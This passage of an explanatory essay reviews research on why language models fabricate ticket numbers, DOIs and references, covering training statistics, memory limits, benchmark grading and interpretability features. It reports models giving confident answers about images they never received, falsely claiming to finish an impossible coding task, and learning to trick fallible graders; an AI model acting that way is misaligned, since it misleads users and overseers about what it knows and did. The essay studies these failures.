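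They then made models less calibrated on purpose. They trained T5-small, a small language model from Google, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas it kept improving in a model without the repeats. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%. The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, but they used small, old models and artificial data. (Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for its journal, so it is not an entirely independent check.)

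### Identifiers with some pattern

Many identifiers are at least partly predictable. PubMed numbers and ticket numbers usually rise over time, so a date narrows down the first few digits. Git calculates a commit hash from the saved change and its history, so a program with that material could work out the hash exactly. For a model that has only a description of the change, the hash is effectively random.

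Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to cases like these by dropping the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They define a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. When a model guesses from the frontier, the expected ratio of true guesses to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If a model has narrowed a ticket number to those starting with 48, it has 100 candidates left, so α and β are both 0.01 and it should make one true guess for every 99 false ones.

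That is 100 times better than guessing all four digits, but still useless to someone who needs the ticket. A partial pattern can also make fabrications look like human copying errors, as in the earlier example of guesses beginning with 48.

Guesses are more useful in fields with stronger patterns. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that a higher singleton rate in the training data led to more correct proposals that the models couldn't have seen. The same tendency to produce unseen statements leads to fabrications rather than discoveries when there is no pattern to learn.

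### References that appear more than once

Citations are the hardest case for the statistical view, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites will usually appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. If most references appear more than once in the training data, their singleton rate is low, and the theorem does not explain why a model would invent them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references probably have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

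They make an exception for very recent publications, which other pages don't yet list. This fits the evidence that models do much worse on recent papers, but it can't explain the many errors in references to older ones.

The statistical view can explain more if we consider each part of a reference separately. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies to each type of fact on its own. A paper's title and first author may appear on dozens of pages, while its DOI, page range and full list of coauthors appear on only a few. The singleton rate could then be low for titles and high for DOIs, which would help explain why models often get the coauthors or DOI wrong when they name a real paper. Nobody appears to have measured these rates in a commercial model's training data, so this remains a plausible guess. It also doesn't explain why models invent whole papers.

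Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation counts as a substitute for how often a paper appears in training data. GPT-4.1 recommended five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi looked up the 100 records in Google Scholar and scored each one 2 if it was completely correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if it did not exist.

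Records with more citations than the median of 818 scored 1.245 on average, compared with 0.725 for the rest. Niimi also measured how closely each of the 81 records of real papers resembled the correct entry. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75) and came close to its maximum above roughly 1,000 citations. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 had memorised such papers almost word for word.

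The trend is probably real, but "almost word for word" is too strong. The reported averages imply that only 17 of the 100 records were completely correct. Even if all 17 were in the more-cited half, about two-thirds of the records there would still contain an error. The similarity score is a poor measure of such errors because it comes from a model that compares the general meaning of two texts, and a wrong page number hardly changes the meaning of a reference, even though it can send a reader to the wrong place.

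The sample also has only five records per topic, from one model in one field. The comparison of averages covers all 100 records, including 19 invented papers, which have no citation counts. If Niimi counted these as uncited, which seems likely, they all fell into the less-cited group and lowered its average. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, so the study can't separate the effect of citations from the effect of age. GPT-4.1 did worst on recent techniques such as LoRA, a way of adapting a language model that takes little compute.

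Even so, singletons alone do not easily explain Niimi's results. A paper with several hundred citations almost certainly appears more than once in the training data, yet GPT-4.1 got many details of such papers wrong.

### Limited memory

A model may see a fact several times and still not store it. Kalai and Vempala note that even a model with far more weights than there are articles in the world can run out of capacity, because the same weights have to hold everything else it learns.

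Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a model with limited memory that only has to recognise the statements it has seen. They removed the problem of unseen facts by assuming a closed world, in which every statement absent from the training data counts as false. They proved that, when training penalises confident mistakes in the usual way, a model without room for every fact uses its memory best by giving every true statement high confidence and some false statements the same high confidence. Forgetting some facts, or becoming less sure of all of them, is a worse use of that memory.

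This is because rejecting false statements takes memory. In their theory, a model that accepts every true statement and a fraction ε of the false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about one false statement in 1,000. Each fault in the payments tracker has 9,999 wrong numbers, so the model would accept about ten of them as well as the right one. Reducing that to one wrong number takes about 13 bits, which is all the information in a four-digit number. A random ten-character DOI suffix would take about 52 bits. If the identifiers followed a pattern, the model could store a short rule instead of each fact separately.

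Guo and Li tested the prediction on small models trained from scratch on random strings, and on larger pretrained models adapted to made-up IDs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. As predicted, the models were highly confident in some false strings as well as the true ones. This work is closer to the subject than most hallucination research because it tested identifiers. But the models judged strings they were given, whereas a chatbot has to produce one. The theory also assumes that a model uses its memory as well as possible, and real training may fall well short of that.

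Limited memory fits the evidence on references better than the singleton bound does. It explains why a model can get a paper wrong after seeing it many times, and why the smallest model from each developer produced the fewest verifiable references in the biomedical test. It also predicts a trade-off, because Guo and Li's result means that a model can avoid false identifiers only by rejecting more true ones, unless developers give it more memory for such facts or an outside source to consult. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained often and seems to have lost several good references for each fabrication it avoided.

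Memory limits matter because identifiers lack a pattern, so they add to that explanation rather than replace it. A fact with no pattern is impossible to infer and also takes a lot of capacity to store.

### Whether the first words force the rest

A rival explanation attributes invented identifiers to the way models write. Once a model has written "The ticket number is PAY-", digits are the only natural continuation. The model is therefore committed to giving a number before it is clear whether it knows one. People who write "actually, I have no idea" halfway through a sentence usually delete it before anyone else reads the text. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model trained on text without such retractions is unlikely to produce one.

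There is good evidence that errors build on earlier errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly. After giving a wrong answer, the models justified it with further false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that errors also build up within a response, and faster in bigger models. It attributes this to self-conditioning, in which a model treats its own earlier words as part of the text it has to continue.

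Kalai and colleagues reply that writing one word at a time is not the root cause. People also speak one word at a time. More importantly, we can write any set of probabilities for whole answers as a series of next-word probabilities, and sampling gives the same results either way. Suppose people in the training data respond to this kind of question with a number 70% of the time and abstain 30% of the time. A calibrated model will do the same, whether it picks a whole answer at once or one token at a time. It starts with "PAY" 70% of the time because 70% of the answers it learned from start that way.

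This reply is correct for sampling, but not when the software always takes the most likely token. In the same example, "I don't know" has a probability of 30% and each of the 10,000 ticket numbers has a probability of only 0.007%, so "I don't know" is more than 4,000 times as likely as any particular number. But the software chooses the first token before the rest, and "PAY" has a probability of 70% while "I" has only 30%, so it gives a ticket number every time. Writing one token at a time therefore does cause fabrication in this case. Kalai and Vempala also allow that it might matter for a different reason, since current models can do only a limited amount of computation before each token.

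The commitment account is most convincing for the later parts of an answer. Once a model has invented a paper's title, no DOI can be correct, but in Linardon and colleagues' test GPT-4o still supplied one for nearly every work it fabricated. ChatGPT similarly produced a full text for *Varghese*.

This explanation is less convincing for the first false identifier. Zhang and colleagues' models could recognise many of their mistakes because they had the relevant knowledge, but a model that has never seen the payments tracker cannot recognise that PAY-3092 is wrong. Models also fabricate when they could abstain before writing anything. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Nothing it had already written committed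 it to a date, though the requested format may have pushed it towards giving one. Post-training could have taught it to abstain at that point, so the statistical account is incomplete without a further reason why it didn't. Kalai and colleagues find one in how developers grade their models.

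## The view that training rewards an answer over a blank

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer will usually guess if a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models are graded this way, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On this view, models first produce falsehoods because of pretraining, and so many survive post-training because the grading rewards guessing.

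### Right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a model is asked on a test for the number of the payments team's ticket but has no access to the tracker. A guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right, so it earns 0.0001 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect to score one point and fabricate 9,999 ticket numbers. It would still outscore a model that always abstains, which makes no errors but scores zero.

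Abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because every abstention scores zero and at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examines how ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) score abstentions. Nine give them no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help to solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations. So even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

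### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 paper has 3.)

If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 3(1 − p), which equals 4p − 3. This is above zero only when p is above 0.75:

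| What the model has to go on | Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the format | 0.01% | 0.0001 | −2.9996 | Abstain |
| The first two digits | 1% | 0.01 | −2.96 | Abstain |
| Two equally likely numbers | 50% | 0.5 | −1 | Abstain |
| A fairly good memory | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| A strong memory | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

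The exact threshold hardly matters for a ticket number that the model has never seen, because any penalty above 1/9,999 of a point would make abstaining the better choice. It matters more for identifiers that the model has partly memorized, such as the DOI of a well-known paper.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because whether a model should guess depends on it. They also argue that the main benchmarks should adopt such penalties instead of leaving them to specialist tests of hallucination.

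The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Their scores per 100 questions under three rules would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
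|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini despite making more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 or more, GPT-5-mini scores much higher than o4-mini but still lower than a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. This comparison is a little harsh because the questions in this run did not mention a penalty.

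### How the pressure could reach a model

The simplest way for a benchmark to affect a model's behaviour is through selection, when a developer compares several versions and releases the one with the best scores. The benchmark itself doesn't change the model's weights. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for these scores throughout development, including when they choose data and training methods. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't document any developer's decision, and a developer can train with a different scoring rule from the one on a public leaderboard.

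Post-training on human preference ratings may also teach models to invent identifiers. People compare two responses to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce the sort of response they prefer. A rater who sees "PAY-3092" next to "I can't see your tracker" may find the ticket number more helpful, especially if the rater can't see the tracker either.

There is little direct evidence that training rewards an answer over a blank. WildBench's rubric favours a flawed answer over an unhelpful one, but it is a benchmark rubric, and a language model applies it. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Training could have both effects, because a rater can recognise a well-known conspiracy theory more easily than a false ticket number.

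Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. The model attempts a question several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker scores only the final answer, a lucky guess scores as high as an answer the model knew. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, says that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

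*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) evaluated models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often showed clear uncertainty, but the final answer was definite. We would expect this pattern from training that rewards an answer over a blank and uses a checker that ignores the reasoning, but the evaluation didn't vary the checker, so it can't identify the cause.

The argument has a gap when applied to identifiers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time, so guessing regularly earns rewards that abstaining doesn't. For a four-digit ticket number, eight guesses include the right answer only 0.08% of the time. When every guess is wrong, guesses and abstentions both score zero, and GRPO, a common training method that scores each attempt relative to the others on the same question, favours neither.

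Right-or-wrong grading barely rewards a model for inventing ticket numbers. The pressure has to be indirect. The model would learn to answer questions where guesses often succeed, then carry the habit over to questions where they almost never do. That may well happen, but the two papers by Kalai and colleagues don't test it. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't discourage fabrications that pretraining has already made likely, and for identifiers this lack of discouragement may matter more than any reward for guessing.

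Experiments that change the reward give the best evidence that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Across several models and datasets, the size of this reward controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The experiments included maths problems, where a model can check its own work, so the results may not fully apply to recalling arbitrary strings.

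Other researchers reward abstention only where it is correct. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) proposes adding unanswerable maths problems to the training data and rewarding only refusals on them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains a small model to follow its refusal by identifying what information is missing or asking for it. For the payments ticket, such a reply would be "I can't see your tracker; could you paste the ticket?"

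### Tests with the input removed

If developers remove something that a question depends on, the model is in much the same position as one asked for a private ticket number.

OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. In 87% of cases, its o3 model gave an answer that OpenAI classed as deceptive. (*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay that Hetzscholdt published under Claude's name, gives the figure as 86.7%.) "Deceptive" here means that the response misrepresented what the model had done or worked out. The test doesn't establish any intent to deceive.

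In the same test, GPT-5's reasoning version did this only 9% of the time. In another test, which required browsing the web with broken tools, the rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, but the training probably contributed, because the improvement was large and the test cases were close to the training tasks.

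GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, which contains a wider range of questions that have no proper answer. It recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. A model can apparently learn to report a missing image without becoming much better at abstaining in general.

The improvement on missing images didn't last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, reports the test separately for prompts with strict and lenient rules about the form of the answer:

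| Test (lower is better) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Sample of real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

(The figures are for the versions that reason before answering. The earlier card didn't split the test by output rules, so its 9% for GPT-5 may not be directly comparable.)

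OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer". A model can't obey that instruction and also report that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to obey. A user who writes "reply with the ticket number only" creates the same conflict, and so does software that requires a model to fill in a field. But the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules, so strict formats can't explain the whole rise.

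These tests are a poor guide to how often users encounter the problem, because most requests don't involve a missing image. The last row of the table shows that OpenAI's overall measure of deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths while fabrication about missing images became much more common.

There is less evidence about later models. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include the missing-image test. The card does report that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking for it when information might be missing. Hetzscholdt's essay reports, second-hand, that in an outside test GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

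Limited memory and facts that appear only once in the training data don't easily explain these results. The image is absent from the model's input, so the model doesn't need to assess its own memory, and GPT-5's low rate shows that a model can detect the absence. The large swings between successive models from one developer also suggest that post-training has a strong influence, though they don't show that benchmark scores are responsible. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's failures partly to a different pressure, to follow instructions exactly.

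### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains on every question never fabricates, but it is useless. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) measures this trade-off by dividing questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it got wrong. After training, the model should abstain on the questions it got wrong but still answer the ones it got right, because abstaining on those makes it less useful.

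The SimpleQA experiment gives an unusually clear estimate of this cost, because Kalai and colleagues tested the same model with and without an instruction to guess:

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction produced 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini had avoided nearly ten errors for each right answer it gave up. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does even a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. In the biomedical reference test, Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have given up far more right answers for each error it avoided.

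Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method for making models abstain more. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it replies "I don't know". This is the recurrence check for references again, except that the model carries it out itself. They tried it on four leading models in February 2026. The wrong and abstained columns below come from subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a point or so:

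| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers lost with the check | Wrong answers avoided with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 10 points | 19 points |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 7 points | 30 points |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 13 points | 32 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 3 points | 10 points |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for each right one, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

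When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because it came from a different version of the check. Abstaining had no benefit without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Both versions need three calls to the model per question, which makes them slower and more expensive.

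How often a model should abstain depends on the use. A guess with a 50% chance of being right may be useful to a colleague who can look up a ticket number in a few seconds, provided that the model labels it as a guess. A lawyer filing a brief needs a much higher chance that each citation is correct. With references, a model can also abstain partially by giving the title and first author but leaving out a DOI it is likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for omitting doubtful details.

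### Whether grading is the main cause

One objection is that base models also fabricate, before anyone has rewarded them for answering. One comparison found little difference between base models and instruction-tuned ones (models trained further to follow requests). Post-training therefore can't be the only cause, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it is. The objection does count against the stronger claim that models would admit their ignorance if tests didn't teach them to bluff, because base models probably never had a tendency to abstain.

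Another objection is that some models abstain often, although the same leaderboards apply to all models. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives SimpleQA results for three reasoning models from one family. The smallest abstained on 58% of questions, the middle one on 52%, and the largest on only 5%. OpenAI's figures show that a developer can release models that abstain often despite the incentives. They also fit the incentive view in one respect, because the accuracy of a developer's largest model attracts the most attention.

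But the difference in size has another possible explanation. In their summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can easily answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. A larger model may likewise have partial knowledge of many more SimpleQA answers, which would make its limits harder to judge.

In 2026, models from different developers still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that scores wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. According to Live in the Future, a website that reproduces some of the scores, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for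 Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it was wrong on about 37% and abstained on 6% at most. This matches the biomedical reference test, in which GPT-5.5 hardly ever declined. If all three developers face similar public benchmarks, their own training choices must account for much of the variation.

A more basic difficulty is that a penalty helps only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. In the February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models the scoring rule, and with one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four still had negative scores without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. They gave too many answers that were less likely to be right than the rule required.

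## The view that a sense of familiarity misfires

A different line of research describes how a model that answers too often could be misjudging what it knows. On this view, post-training gives the model a mechanism that stops it from answering, and something familiar in the question can turn that mechanism off. The model fabricates an answer when this happens even though it doesn't know the requested fact.

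### The brake in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a brake in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, patterns that appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. A circuit is a set of features that strengthen or weaken one another.

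The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. Haiku answered "Basketball" to the first question and apologised that it couldn't find a record of Batkin. The circuits behind the two answers suggest the following steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default.
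2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned a lot about that person, the name also activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features.
4. With the default suppressed, other features determine the answer. For Jordan, some promote "basketball" in particular and others promote any sport.

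Batkin's name doesn't trigger step 3, so the default stays on and the model declines.

This default seems to come from post-training. When the researchers removed the conversation format and had Haiku complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it continued with "Pickleball". The statistical view predicts this for a model that has learned the form of an answer but not its content.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

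The researchers then asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a much less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. The model had learned things about Karpathy, but the features didn't track whether it could recall a paper by him. Once the features had suppressed the default, the model named the most plausible paper it could.

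The researchers tested this account by raising or suppressing features while the model was answering:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" features | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Raise "known answer" features | Gives a false answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
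| Jordan's sport | Raise "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |

The Karpathy result is the most important, because the error arose without any interference and went away when the researchers removed its supposed cause. The last result is a problem for the account. If unfamiliar-name features strengthen the default, raising them should have made the model decline, but it did not.

The method has other limits. According to *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the technique, the researchers trace a "replacement model", in which a more interpretable component approximates some parts of the original model. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some apparent mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts, compared with their normal activity, to get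 interesting effects. They chose to publish cases where the method worked, including only this one natural error about a paper.

By the definitions used here, that error is a mix-up, not a fabrication, because the paper exists. The circuit explains why Haiku answered instead of declining, but not whether the model will name a real paper by someone else or one that doesn't exist. That probably depends on what the model has memorised about the subject.

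### Why a request for an identifier might release the brake

Suppose a user asks for the number of the payments team's ticket about failed refunds. Payments, tickets and refunds are all familiar, and the only unfamiliar thing is the number, which isn't in the question. The same is true of most requests for references. A prompt about heart disease names a subject that appears often in any model's training data, but the model may be unable to recall the paper that would support a particular sentence.

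A misfiring sense of familiarity could help explain why models so rarely declined in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. It could also explain why a model that has learned a paper's title supplies a false DOI. But both explanations are extrapolations, because the published circuits concern people's names, and I know of no study that traces how a model produces a ticket number or a DOI.

If this account is right, a model should also fabricate most about moderately familiar things, because it can recall facts about very familiar things and declines to answer questions about wholly unfamiliar ones. The statistical view doesn't predict this pattern. The available evidence covers only the upper half of that range. GPT-4o fabricated more references on body dysmorphic disorder than on major depression, but both are established diagnoses. A fair test would include invented disorders, to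 see whether fabrication falls again.

### Earlier evidence from smaller models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in openly available models, mainly two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

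They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded mostly to known names of all four types, and another mostly to unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*, so resembling a famous name wasn't enough to make a name count as known.

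The researchers changed these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names:

- When they raised the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time.
- When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce that feature, it declined much less often than before.
- When they raised the "known" feature, it declined slightly less often than before.

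In one of their examples, raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. In another, raising the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

The steering therefore easily made the model decline, but it had only a small effect when it raised the sense of familiarity, which is the change that should cause fabrication. The researchers had to use changes about twice the overall size of the model's normal activations. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

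The autoencoders came from the base model, but their features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction between known and unknown names that the model had learned in pretraining. The features also affected recall. Raising the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name, from which they normally retrieve facts.

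The experiment left out the names that matter most for the misfire account: familiar ones, like Karpathy's, for which the model is missing facts. Ferrando and colleagues discarded a name if a model got only one fact about it right, to keep the two groups distinct.

### Which parts of a reference fail

A reference has several parts, and a model may know some of them and not others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked at each part separately in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each, for references on 50 topics in computer science. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time, in one of eight citation styles, and collected about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in total. Software checked each part against OpenAlex, and a model with web search then reviewed the references that failed. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200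 verdicts and agreed with 93% of them.

These are the shares of correct entries for five of the models when the request was for 15 references:

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1% | 38.6% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 10.3% | 26.6% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 9.1% | 25.9% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
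| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 13.3% | 29.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% |

Author names were the weakest part for all nine models at every list length. The much stronger models in the biomedical test had the same weakness.

Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. When the base version of Qwen3-30B had to give five references, it got 57.1% of the titles right, or about three per list. When it had to give 15, it got 32.5% right, or about five per list. The ten extra references added about two correct titles and eight wrong ones. Across all the models, the first two references in a list were the most reliable, and the error rate rose sharply at the third.

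We would expect this if familiarity with the topic controls whether a model answers. The topic is as familiar at the fifteenth reference as at the first, although the model may have run out of papers it can recall by then.

The citation style made almost no difference. No two styles differed by as much as four percentage points on any part of the citation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Model size mattered more, as Qwen2.5-32B gave correct DOIs more than twice as often as the 14-billion-parameter version.

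Instruction tuning had little effect, as the two Qwen3 rows show, but this is weak evidence about whether post-training can teach a model to decline. The researchers asked for a fixed number of references and required the output to have fields for a title, authors, venue, year and DOI, which gave a model that had learned to decline little opportunity to do so.

Three of the nine models were distilled, meaning that developers trained them on the output of a larger model, in this case the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues conclude that distillation made recall worse. In lists of 15, the distilled 14-billion-weight model got 0.4% of references fully right, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version. The distilled 32-billion-weight model also did worse overall, but not on every part, as the paper claims, because its author lists were correct slightly more often.

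Qwen2.5-32B's DOIs were right more often than its titles, so at least 13% of its references must have had a "correct" DOI and a wrong title. The checking method may explain this. If a reference had a DOI, the software used it to find the record and then compared the other parts with that record. An invented title with an unrelated paper's DOI could then score as a correct DOI with everything else wrong. In that case, the 53.5% figure for DOIs partly measures how often the model reproduces DOIs that exist, not how often it gives the right one.

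### Reading errors from the activations

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-32B's activations differ between correct and false entries. They used probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input and score how likely each entry is to be false. They trained one probe for each part of a reference and tested each on topics that were not in its training data.

They measured success by AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false entry a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three false entries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The false entry scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

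The probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part of the reference they were trained on. On other parts, such as when the researchers tested a title probe on years, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. The researchers conclude that Qwen represents errors in each part separately. If so, it has no general signal for an invented reference that covers authors, titles and DOIs alike.

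That conclusion may be too strong. A probe uses whatever best predicts errors in its training data, and it can ignore a weaker signal that all the parts share. Some of what it uses may also have little to do with knowledge. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, after little processing. It may have learned only that some years are wrong more often than others, which would be useless for judging a title. In a repeat of the test on Mistral Small, the probes transferred between parts noticeably better.

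### Changing individual neurons

The researchers then tried to find the neurons responsible, meaning individual units in the model's network. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million neurons of the relevant kind. The researchers selected those whose activity consistently predicted errors across repeated samples of the data, which left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they repeated the selection with the labels shuffled, they found none.

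They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by four or set it to zero. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero. Each row of this table shows the accuracy of one part when they changed that part's own neurons:

| Part | Unchanged model | Selected neurons × 4 | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
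| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

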